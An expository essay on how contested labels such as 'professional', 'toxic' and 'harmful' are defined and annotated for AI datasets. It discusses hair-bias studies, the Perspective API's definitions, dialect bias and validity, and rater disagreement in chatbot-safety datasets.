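| Study 3: 150 White women | Same | 2.69 | 1.84 |
| Study 3: 141 Black women | Same | 3.29 | 1.63 |

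In each study, the overall difference between hairstyles was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a change in hairstyle. The difference remained after Opie and Phillips adjusted for how attractive the raters found the woman. In the first study, Black and White women with straight hair got similar ratings.

Raters penalized natural hair but did not generally judge it unprofessional. The first group rated it close to "somewhat professional", and even the harshest group's average in the later studies was on the "disagree" side of the scale. Raters also differed more about natural hair than about straight hair, with standard deviations of 1.63 and 0.91 in the second study. Opie and Phillips report a reliability of 0.79 for that study's questions, but this measures how well one person's answers to the three questions fit together, not whether two people agree.

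Black raters judged natural hair more harshly than White raters did. Opie and Phillips suggest that Black raters worry more about a hairstyle confirming other people's stereotypes. Another explanation is that the raters were predicting how a candidate would be received. The later studies asked about fit with "corporate America", and a woman who had faced discrimination might expect trouble for a candidate whose hair she considered professional. In the third study, 25 of 75 Black women mentioned natural hair as a disadvantage, compared with 12 of 84 White women, and one wrote that it would probably intimidate White employers. The first study asked about professionalism directly, but only 19 of its participants were Black, too few to compare the groups.

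In a 2020 study, Christy Zhou Koval and Ashleigh Shelby Rosette had 480 people act as recruiters. According to Daily Herald's *Black women's natural hair may hinder job prospects, study finds*, the participants rated Black women with natural hair as less professional and less competent than Black women with straightened hair. White women got the same ratings whether their hair was curly or straight. In another experiment, people who saw a Black candidate with straightened hair called her more "polished, refined and respectable" than did people who saw her with natural hair. Guy (2020) reported in *Black women with natural hairstyles are less likely to get job interviews* that the effect was stronger in industries where people usually dress conservatively.

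The result for curly-haired White women is hard to explain if the recruiters were applying a rule about hair. A model trained on the recruiters' ratings would need to detect race as well as curls to reproduce those ratings.

### AI systems as recruiters

AI models that look at pictures also respond to clothes and settings. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) had nine models choose between pictures of job candidates, hotels, houses and products. An image editor changed the lighting, background and other details while trying to keep the person or object the same, then revised the picture using feedback from a judge model. Averaged over the nine models, a first edit typically raised a picture's chance of being chosen by 20 to 40 percentage points. For job candidates, the changes that helped included formal business clothes and an office background.

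Human choices also shifted in a test with 154 people, who chose the original pictures about 30% of the time and the final versions between 62% and 68% of the time. These figures pool all four kinds of picture, so they don't isolate the effect of a suit. Cherep and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and marked a choice as inconsistent if it depended on the order. This tests whether a model's choices are consistent, but a consistent preference for suits is no evidence that the person in the suit would do the job better, since the same artificial person appeared with and without one.

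Alvero and colleagues saw less influence in a small pilot. Models could identify the pictures they were given but didn't consistently use them in hiring judgments. The pilot used deliberately out-of-place pictures and was only a technical check, so it doesn't contradict the larger study.

A face often provides no evidence about what a recruiter wants to know. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested whether eight models would recognise this by pairing 1,505 photographs of faces with 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and health care. One question asks whether the person meets all the mandatory qualifications for a professional office job, and the correct answer is "cannot tell". On questions about roles and conditions that a face can't reveal, the best model guessed 5% of the time and the worst 99%. The worst model guessed about nearly everyone, so the gap between demographic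 groups was only 0.7 percentage points. Seven of the eight models were fairly small open models, so the best current systems may do better.

Models can also identify the same detail in a picture and draw different conclusions from it. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), five models had to choose an occupation for a person in a portrait, and some that identified the same turban chose different occupations. The instructions required an answer despite the limited context, so the test couldn't show whether the models would otherwise have declined.

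Systems that judge text have shown biases in different directions. Stanford University (2025) reported that ChatGPT rated older men higher on résumés it had written itself, even when the starting information was the same. The résumés it wrote also made women younger and less experienced. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments that changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, in which the models favoured women and people of colour over White men. *AI Models Show Covert Racism, According to New Study* (Lleshi, 2024) summarises an earlier study of speech patterns, in which models were less likely to match users of African American English with jobs, especially prestigious ones. These results show that a builder can't assume which group a model will favour, though none of them directly measures professionalism.

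### Judging a feature and judging a breach

Writing a dress code is one way to avoid a vague word like "professional." A builder could then ask people whether each outfit has the features the code forbids, and use software to determine from their answers whether the outfit breaks the code. This seems more objective than asking people for that judgment directly, and logically the two methods should give the same result.

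As the dress-code experiment mentioned earlier showed, they don't. For that study, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four rules, each of which an item broke if it had at least one of three features:

| Setting | Forbidden features | People who labelled features | People who judged breaches | Average excess of breaches when inferred from features |
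|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirts | 439 | 601 | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 241 | 262 | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in flats | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive-looking | 402 | 573 | 15–20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about personal characteristics; threats; obscenity | 268 | 258 | Under 8 points |

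The study recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each setting had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each set of instructions. The first group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a breach whenever someone said that any of the three features was present. The second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

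The feature labels led to more findings of a breach in all four settings. The two methods gave significantly different verdicts on 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the verdicts differed significantly on 63%. The people judging breaches also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. For example, they were less willing to call a skirt short when they had to decide whether it broke a rule.

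The second group may have answered differently because it knew more about the purpose. "High skin exposure" might mean one thing at a party and another at an office. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, before it labeled the features. Its labels still differed from the direct judgments.

Simple arithmetic could also account for part of the gap. Suppose that an outfit has none of the forbidden features, but a labeller has a 10% chance of mistakenly seeing each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

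1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

so she will condemn 27% of innocent outfits. Someone who answers a single question about the rule has only one chance to make such a mistake. This doesn't explain why the second group reported the individual features less often, although people who had just cleared an outfit had a reason to say that it lacked them. Asking for the features before the verdict didn't significantly change the verdicts, nor did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it.

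Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken, because a wrong accusation may do more harm than a wrong description. This is plausible, but they present it only as a hypothesis, and the gaps were larger for meals and dogs than for people's clothes and comments. Perhaps the hypothesis still explains the result for dogs, if participants were thinking of the owner.

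The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using direct judgments as the standard. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported breaches more often. The loss in accuracy was as large as from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while switching to direct judgments improved it by 5.5. The results for comments varied considerably between training runs. On a larger existing collection of comments, models trained on feature labels again found more breaches.

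We should expect a model trained on direct judgments to do better when it is tested on direct judgments. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a model does when trained on the wrong labels for a chosen purpose, but doesn't establish that the purpose was right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should determine the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it. Their participants had no responsibility for the imaginary schools and flats, and a head teacher might be stricter. Because the researchers chose items that arguably had a forbidden feature, the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection.

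### A perfect detector with rejected verdicts

People in that experiment could reasonably disagree about whether a skirt was short. But software can apply a written rule badly even when every feature label is correct. Suppose a hospital forbids staff to wear clothing with text or images, and the three managers who wrote the rule also decide complaints. A detector examines 1,000 staff photographs and correctly finds text or images in 200. The software reports 200 breaches, and the managers review them:

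| Clothing | Photographs | Software's verdict | Managers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan or cartoon | 120 | Breach | Breach |
| Hospital's own logo | 50 | Breach | No breach |
| Small maker's mark | 20 | Breach | No breach |
| Union logo | 10 | Breach | No breach, by two votes to one |
| No text or image | 800 | No breach | No breach |

The detector is right about all 1,000 photographs, but the managers reject 80 of the software's verdicts. Overall accuracy is 92%, but 40% of the accused staff did nothing the managers object to. A table of prototypes wouldn't reveal the problem, because every example of "text or image" really would show text or an image.

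The managers can fix most of this by exempting the hospital's logo and makers' marks. The software will then report 130 breaches, and only the ten union logos will be in dispute. Two managers consider them harmless, while the third thinks political messages make patients uncomfortable. Better photographs won't settle the disagreement, and the nurses who wear the logos may ask why managers get to decide.

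### Who may set the standard

An employer has an obvious claim to set rules for dress and hair, because it is responsible for the work. A factory can require long hair to be tied back near machines, and a hospital can ban loose sleeves that spread infection. The claim is weaker when a rule exists to please customers. If customers prefer straight hair because of racial prejudice, an employer who enforces their preference is acting on that prejudice too. Rosette explains in *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, that many Western standards of professional appearance are based on how White people look, with straightened hair as the benchmark for women.

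Members of a profession know what the work requires, but they don't agree on what counts as professional either. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker and Atkinson, 2026) describes an older idea of medical professionalism, which emphasises detachment, autonomy and self-regulation, and a newer one based on collaboration, transparency and accountability to society. Supporters of both claim the physician William Osler as their model. Bowker and Atkinson conclude that further literature reviews can't produce an agreed definition, because the dispute is about values. Members of a profession also have a stake in the definition, since one based on self-regulation leaves them in charge.

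Educators still have to pass or fail their students. Bowker and Atkinson recommend that educators state which conception they are using, keep it open to revision, and involve patients, trainees and dissenting clinicians in defining it. A pass mark would then be a commitment they have to defend rather than a fact they claim to have discovered. A dataset's builders could do the same with "professional", though stating a definition doesn't by itself give them the authority to impose it on applicants.

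The people being judged know things that others may miss, such as how much time and money it takes to straighten their hair. They should have a say, but asking them to label photographs is a poor way to give them one. Opie and Phillips's results suggest that a builder who recruited Black annotators to make the labels fairer might collect harsher ones, particularly if the builder asked them what employers would accept. Those being judged also can't have the only say, just as a surgeon can't exempt herself from handwashing because she finds it tedious.

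The law can overrule all of these groups, and there is usually a public procedure for changing it. It can still be wrong, as apartheid's register of races showed. It can forbid a hospital from using certain reasons to decide which nurse is the most professional, but it can't determine which nurse that is.

### Old examples after a new law

California's CROWN Act of 2019 extended the state's definition of race to cover hair texture and styles such as braids, locks and twists. An employer there may not reject an applicant because she wears locks, even if every manager and customer finds them unprofessional. JBHE's *Study Finds Black Women With Natural Hair Styles Face Bias in Job Searches* (2020) quotes Rosette as saying that such protections were still fairly recent and less widespread than they should be.

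The Act changed what employers may do without immediately changing what recruiters thought. If someone had repeated the hairstyle experiments in Los Angeles the day after it took effect, the ratings would probably have been much the same. A model trained on the recruiters' old labels would have matched their ratings as well as before. But a Californian employer would no longer have been justified in using those labels where they penalised natural hair.

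Suppose the model stores prototypes like those in Colamonaco and colleagues' face classifier, and one prototype pairs a picture of braids with "not professional". Changing that label would work better than deleting the prototype, because after a deletion the model would compare braids with the remaining hair prototypes. If the closest one showed uncombed hair and was also labeled "not professional", an applicant with braids would get the same result as before. But the recruiters may also have let hair affect other labels, as the participants in Koval and Rosette's experiment did with "polished". If the final prediction uses any label affected this way, it would still penalize braids.

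The editor can test for this without first settling what "professional" means. She can change only the hair in a portrait and check whether the final score changes, much as Opie and Phillips did with human raters. If it does, the score still depends on a factor that the law forbids. If it doesn't, she has removed that factor, but she hasn't shown that the rest of the score is a good basis for hiring.

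As with the edit to "pointy nose", her repair will look like a mistake if she tests it against the old labels, and a company that chose the model that best matched those labels would go back to the unrepaired one. Testing the repair requires new labels from people who know the new rule, or at least a record of when and where the old labels were made. The old labels are still worth keeping for a researcher or a court that wants to know how recruiters treated braids before the law changed.

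## Toxic comments and the Perspective API

An old label is more useful when we know how people made it, and "toxic" is unusually well documented. Most of the documentation concerns the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends the service a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It can also request scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes. Perspective API's *How it Works* describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

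The part about leaving reflects how the project began. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that the project grew out of a meeting with women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and that websites receive too many comments for human moderators to read.

### The annotators' instructions

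Jigsaw hired crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions included eight sample comments and a definition, but the definition differed from the public one. It covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the instructions accept either:

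| Comment | Public definition | Annotators' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| An insult that makes its target leave | Toxic | Toxic |
| An insult in a forum where everyone enjoys a row | Not toxic | Toxic |
| A courteous bore's family tree, posted in every thread until people leave | Not toxic | Toxic |
| A recipe for soup | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Jigsaw trained a second group of models on comments that moderators at The New York Times had judged. A former community editor there recalled that the moderators had rejected most comments under a single tag, "inflammatory". He said they would have used more specific tags if they had known that the tags would be used to train software.

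Jigsaw presents the score as the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example of a system that might predict 70% for a comment that seven out of ten raters call toxic. A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6.

Even this reading can mislead. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.8 is accurate for that collection, so that the odds are 4 to 1 that the comment is toxic. On a gardening forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become

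4 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21

which is a probability of about 17%. A moderator who took 0.8 to mean 80% would be wrong about most of the comments with that score.

### Users and closure

At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. Its users included The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the comment platform Disqus. Jigsaw advised against removing comments automatically, because the models would always make some mistakes. But Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes software that warns commenters and rejects any comment above a set score, 0.8 by default.

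Researchers also used Perspective to measure online hostility, filter language models' training text, and grade their output. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes it as the accepted standard for toxicity, largely because a popular test of language models relied on it.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers users no help in moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so people can keep studying it.

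### Who leaves a discussion?

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They object to the definition mainly because the same comment repels some readers and attracts others, so "likely to make someone leave" can't describe the text alone. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies.

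This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a comment can drive five people out of a discussion and still raise total activity by starting an argument among fifty others. But the basic objection is right, because whether a comment drives people away depends on who reads it, just as whether most people find a face attractive depends on which people we ask. Jigsaw could have answered the objection by specifying a population of readers, but it never did.

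Their second objection is that Jigsaw never fixed the scope of the attributes. It defined each one in a single sentence, without explaining how they differ, how they relate to toxicity, or whether the list is complete. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google and Jigsaw researchers, gives two of these definitions. An insult includes any "negative comment towards a person or a group of people", and an identity attack includes negative comments that target someone's identity. A negative comment about Methodists fits both, and neither definition determines whether it is toxic.

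Because the scope was so loose, researchers could use the toxicity score for hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. The results were sometimes poor. In a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

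Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models, although the models' answers had not changed.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse.

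### One comment at four levels

Separating the decisions behind a score helps show where the trouble with "toxic" comes from. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The background concept is the broad idea with all its rival meanings. The systematized concept is the version someone has chosen and spelled out. The instrument is whatever produces the scores, including the instructions, the annotators and any trained model. The measurements are the scores.

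Goyal and colleagues report a comment that works well as an example at each level. Someone on a news site wrote that a man was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five raters in a control group called this toxic, but none of five African American raters did. Perspective gave the comment a score of 0.56.

| Level | The comment | What examples can do | What somebody has to argue for |
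|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Rude to another reader, or a protest against prejudice, or both | Show that people have different things in mind | Whose understandings to consider |
| Systematized concept | Toxic if the definition covers accusing other readers of prejudice | Expose cases that the wording forgot | Which definition this forum should use |
| Instrument | Five votes to none in one group, none to five in the other | Teach raters the chosen definition | Whose ratings count and how to combine them |
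| Measurements | 0.56 | Help show whether the model reacts to the word "brown" | Whether 0.56 is enough to hide the comment |

The second level matters most here. Wallach and colleagues define a related concept, language that demeans social groups, by a list of patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and raters count how many appear in a text. The comment about the terrorist makes neither comparison. If a forum instead counts accusations that other readers are prejudiced, the comment contains one. Both definitions are clear, and careful raters could learn either from a page of examples and counterexamples. But the forum's owner can't learn from that page whether people should be free to make such accusations.

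The clean split between the two groups may be partly due to chance. If each group were evenly divided about a comment, all five raters from one would disagree with all five from the other about once in 500 comments, and Goyal and colleagues picked from the most extreme cases among 25,500. More raters would show how much the groups disagree, but not whose view the forum should follow.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) gives examples a more formal role in measuring social concepts. Before running any statistics, researchers collect texts that their community agrees are high, low or borderline cases. Experts then check whether the instrument ranks these texts plausibly and which cues seem to drive the scores. This is a good way to catch a model that reacts to the word "brown". It works less well for the comment itself, because people who disagree about whether the comment is toxic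 won't agree on where it belongs in the collection.

### Three tests of validity

A set of toxicity scores can fail in several ways, and Wallach and colleagues describe tests that look for different failures.

**Content validity** means that the definition covers the important parts of the broad concept and that the instrument follows the definition. One can test much of this by reading. The annotators' "or otherwise" fails the second part because it lets in comments that the public definition leaves out. Asking people who know the subject from experience helps with the first part. Wallach and colleagues describe a list of demeaning patterns that left out calling disabled people "inspirational". An outsider might never see such a polite remark as toxic.

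**Convergent validity** is whether the scores resemble those from other, already validated instruments. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared Perspective's scores for tweets with those of two other tools. The correlation was 0.85 with Detoxify, an open-source program, and 0.72 with OpenAI's moderation service, though neither figure can show that the tools measure the right thing. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so it may have inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity along with any mistakes in the labels. The comparison with OpenAI's service is more informative, although that service uses different categories and the researchers took the highest of its scores.

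**Predictive validity** is whether the scores predict something outside the concept that should accompany it. A forum could score every comment for a month, record who read each one, and check whether readers of high-scoring comments were less likely to return. Leaving is part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so this would partly test the definition itself. Complaints to moderators would be a more independent outcome. If the scores predicted neither departures nor complaints, it would be hard to see a use for them.

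### Why predicting departures isn't enough

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members. A man posts that he and his boyfriend are getting married, and 60 members leave in disgust. Another member replies with an insult about gay people, and the forum's 20 gay members leave. A score that predicted departures perfectly would rate the announcement three times as toxic as the insult. If the moderators removed the highest-scoring comments first, they would remove the announcement before the insult.

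The score accurately predicts whether readers will leave, but it is the wrong basis for removing comments because it counts every departure equally, whatever the reason. The gay members have a fair complaint about the insult, but the other 60 are not entitled to a forum where nobody mentions gay weddings. A moderator who removes the announcement lets the least tolerant readers decide what others can post.

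Prediction can also mislead when comments don't cause the departures they predict. If a factory closes, angry comments may fill the local forum just as people move away to find work. The comments will predict who leaves, but removing them won't stop people from moving. A moderator may have good reason to remove a comment that drives nobody away, such as a threat that its target never saw.

Jigsaw's annotators mostly gave descriptive labels, but a website that rejects every comment that scores above 0.8 is using the scores as normative labels. Descriptive and normative labels differed in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, and Jigsaw's annotators never saw the website's rule.

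### Dialect and the people who label

The best-known evidence against toxicity models concerns dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained models on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English or by self-identified African Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data. With all five sets, the classifiers tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for standard American English.

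What annotators knew about a tweet was part of the cause. They were significantly less likely to call it offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its dialect. Some may have realised that a phrase they would have taken as an insult was friendly, and others may just have become more cautious.

Names of groups caused a similar problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that Perspective gave a sentence agreeing with the previous comment a 32% chance of being toxic when it began "As a Black woman", compared with 3% when it began "As a French man". Jigsaw responded to such errors by adding Wikipedia articles that contained these words to its training data as non-toxic examples. According to Rieder and Skop, this worked well for the terms Jigsaw had selected, but it depended on someone selecting them.

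Later studies examined how annotators' beliefs and backgrounds relate to their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The annotators' own race made no difference to their ratings of these posts, which surprised the researchers. Recruiting annotators by race alone may therefore not fix the problem. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

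Goyal and colleagues tested most directly whether raters' identity affects how they label toxicity. They had three groups of American raters label the same 25,500 news comments: an African American group, an LGBTQ group and a control group with neither identity. Five people from each group rated each comment. On average, the groups barely differed. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's and not significantly different from the African American group's.

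The groups disagreed in both directions, so the averages understate how much they disagreed on individual comments. On about 12% of the comments, the African American group's mean rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was nearly the same. With only five raters from each group per comment, chance would produce some of these gaps. But 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about 49% of those with no gap.

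The researchers then trained a model on each group's labels and compared the three models with Perspective. The scores below give the chance that a model ranks a toxic or hateful text above a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | HateCheck (test cases for hate speech) | Civil Comments (news comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on control group's labels | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Trained on African American group's labels | 0.71 | 0.91 |
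| Trained on LGBTQ group's labels | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Perspective | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Perspective came first on Civil Comments and last on the other test. It had far more training data, and the Civil Comments labels came from Jigsaw's own kind of annotation, so its success there mainly shows that it had learned to label comments as Jigsaw's raters did.

The dialect gap persists. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model gave posts in African American English a median score of about 0.05, while scores for standard English were mostly close to zero. These typical scores are far too low to trigger a removal, but the scores for African American English extend much higher, so a fixed threshold would probably flag more of those posts.

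Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that such models both silence some people and leave others unprotected because they judge words instead of what a message does. They tested five open systems, including two current ones, on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. The study didn't include Perspective, but it does show that newer models haven't solved the problem.

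### The case for Perspective

Human moderators can't read everything, and the work can harm them. Suppose a newspaper gets 10,000 comments a day, 300 of them abusive, and its moderators have time to read 1,000. If they read at random, they will find about 30 abusive ones. If they start with the comments Perspective scores highest, and the top 1,000 contain 80% of the abuse, they will find 240. The score only has to put comments in a useful order, because a person still decides what to remove. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic conditions, though it still did poorly.

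Consistency is another advantage. A tired moderator may remove a comment at midnight that she would have left up at noon, while any one version of Perspective gives the same text the same score. But the same words can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". A stranger might send this to a 13-year-old, or her older brother might send it while planning a surprise present. A program given only the message has to treat both cases alike.

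The best part of this case is that Jigsaw published its definition of toxicity. Critics could show that the annotators' instructions departed from the definition, which they couldn't have done if Jigsaw hadn't made both public. Mistakes are much harder to find when a company trains a model on "bad comments" and never explains what it means by the phrase. Websites could also choose their own attributes and thresholds, so Jigsaw didn't impose a single standard of removal, although it did supply every site with the same idea of toxicity.

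### Spelling out a concept with AI

Jigsaw's one-sentence definitions left out a lot of detail, but writing better ones is slow. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write a first draft, using OpenAI's o3 in two ways. One version wrote a detailed specification from a single prompt. The other reviewed the literature, staged a discussion among simulated experts, and then revised its draft several times. Both produced lists of patterns with defined parts, such as a target group and a way of expressing hatred towards it.

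The researchers tried this on hate-based rhetoric and on empathy in chatbots. For each concept, one expert spent about 15 hours scoring the two AI drafts and a third specification, which the researchers had adapted from an earlier human-written paper. For hate-based rhetoric, all three got 1 out of 5 for clarity, but the AI drafts got 3 for detail, compared with 1 for the adapted specification. For empathy, the single-prompt draft got 4 for clarity, compared with 1 for the more elaborate process and 2 for the adapted specification. Both experts were co-authors of the study, and the earlier papers weren't written for this format, so the scores don't show that AI writes better definitions than people do.

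The drafts had some basic faults. One defined "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Another listed protected characteristics in its definition of a target group but left some of them out of the options for annotators. A newer model might well avoid such faults, and a careful editor could fix them.

The two AI drafts also divided up the same concept differently, and a better model may not fix this. The researchers labelled a set of texts with each draft and tested how well one set of labels predicted the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than knowing how common each label is. For hate-based rhetoric, the results were 0.39 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. For empathy, they were about 0.3. Someone who asks for a specification of "toxic" will therefore get one of several versions, and has to decide whether it suits the forum.

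Agarwal and colleagues agree that people must make this judgment, and that simulated experts can't replace real experts or the people a definition affects. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) similarly say that their method for breaking "unfairness" into parts brings out the moral assumptions behind a measure so that people can discuss them, but doesn't resolve the disagreements.

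The drafts seem worth having when used this way. Jigsaw gave crowd workers eight sample comments and a one-sentence definition, so each worker had to decide whether accusing a stranger of prejudice was toxic. A draft could list such accusations as a separate pattern, with examples on both sides of the line. The forum's owner would then have to decide whether to include the pattern before anyone labelled a comment. Members who disliked the decision would at least know what it was and whom to complain to.

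## Harmful chatbot replies

A forum's owner defines "toxic" for the people who post there, but a company that trains a chatbot has to define "harmful" for all its users. The word is also ambiguous. "This reply is harmful" can be a prediction that the reply will injure someone or a judgment that the chatbot should not have given it.

Suppose a chatbot gives beginners a sensible plan for running a marathon. If a hundred thousand people follow it, some will damage their knees, but hardly anyone would want the chatbot to refuse. Now suppose the chatbot makes a crude joke to a man who has just mentioned his wife's death. He closes the window unharmed, but most people would say the chatbot should not have made the joke. A doctor could test the prediction about knees by comparing runners who followed the plan with runners who didn't, but no such comparison would settle whether the joke was acceptable.

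### One label for injuries and offences

Instructions to raters often combine predicting what a reply will cause with judging whether it is harmful. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) contains one such set, written for a language model that imitates raters from different groups. It lists six forms of harm, including bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm but also obscene language and insensitive treatment of serious topics. Bad medical advice is dangerous even if nobody objects to it, while a swear word has little effect on a reader who doesn't mind it. The rater gives one answer for all six, so two people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful even when they agree about everything it will cause.

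In safety training, a company uses labels like these to reward a model for some replies and penalise it for others. The model learns to avoid whatever the raters called harmful, but the label doesn't record whether they expected an injury or disapproved of the tone.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to show how much people disagree about such labels. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked unusually many raters to judge the chatbot's last reply. One of their two sets has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 80 from the United States and 93 from India, with 60 to 70 people rating each conversation. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by each of 123 American raters. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of them for poor work, which left 104.

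The questions covered dangerous content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the reply unsafe overall. A rater who thought a reply could get someone killed therefore gave the same overall rating as one who thought it promoted a brand, although the dataset also keeps their separate answers. As with the three-feature dress code, the rule also inflates the number of unsafe ratings, because each question adds another chance of a mistaken "yes". Even a rater with only a 2% chance of such a mistake on each of the 16 questions would call about 28% of harmless replies unsafe, if the mistakes are independent.

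In the smaller set, just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Safety experts also labelled these conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. For 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened for only 4%. The experts also wrote the company's guidelines, so they may have been marking breaches of those guidelines where the crowd saw no danger.

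### How ratings vary between groups

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. People can find this reply unacceptable without expecting it to lead to injury, and the history of lynching gives Black Americans a particular reason to find it so.

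Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between most racial groups once they held gender, age and education constant. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call one unsafe, so averaging the two groups of women together would have hidden both results.

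Later studies also report much disagreement, though some of their figures need careful interpretation. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Ratings of the same reply differed in 85.3% of cases. But about three people rated each reply on a five-point scale, and any difference counted, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". If three people chose at random, their ratings would differ 96% of the time. The differences between groups are more informative. For example, men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did.

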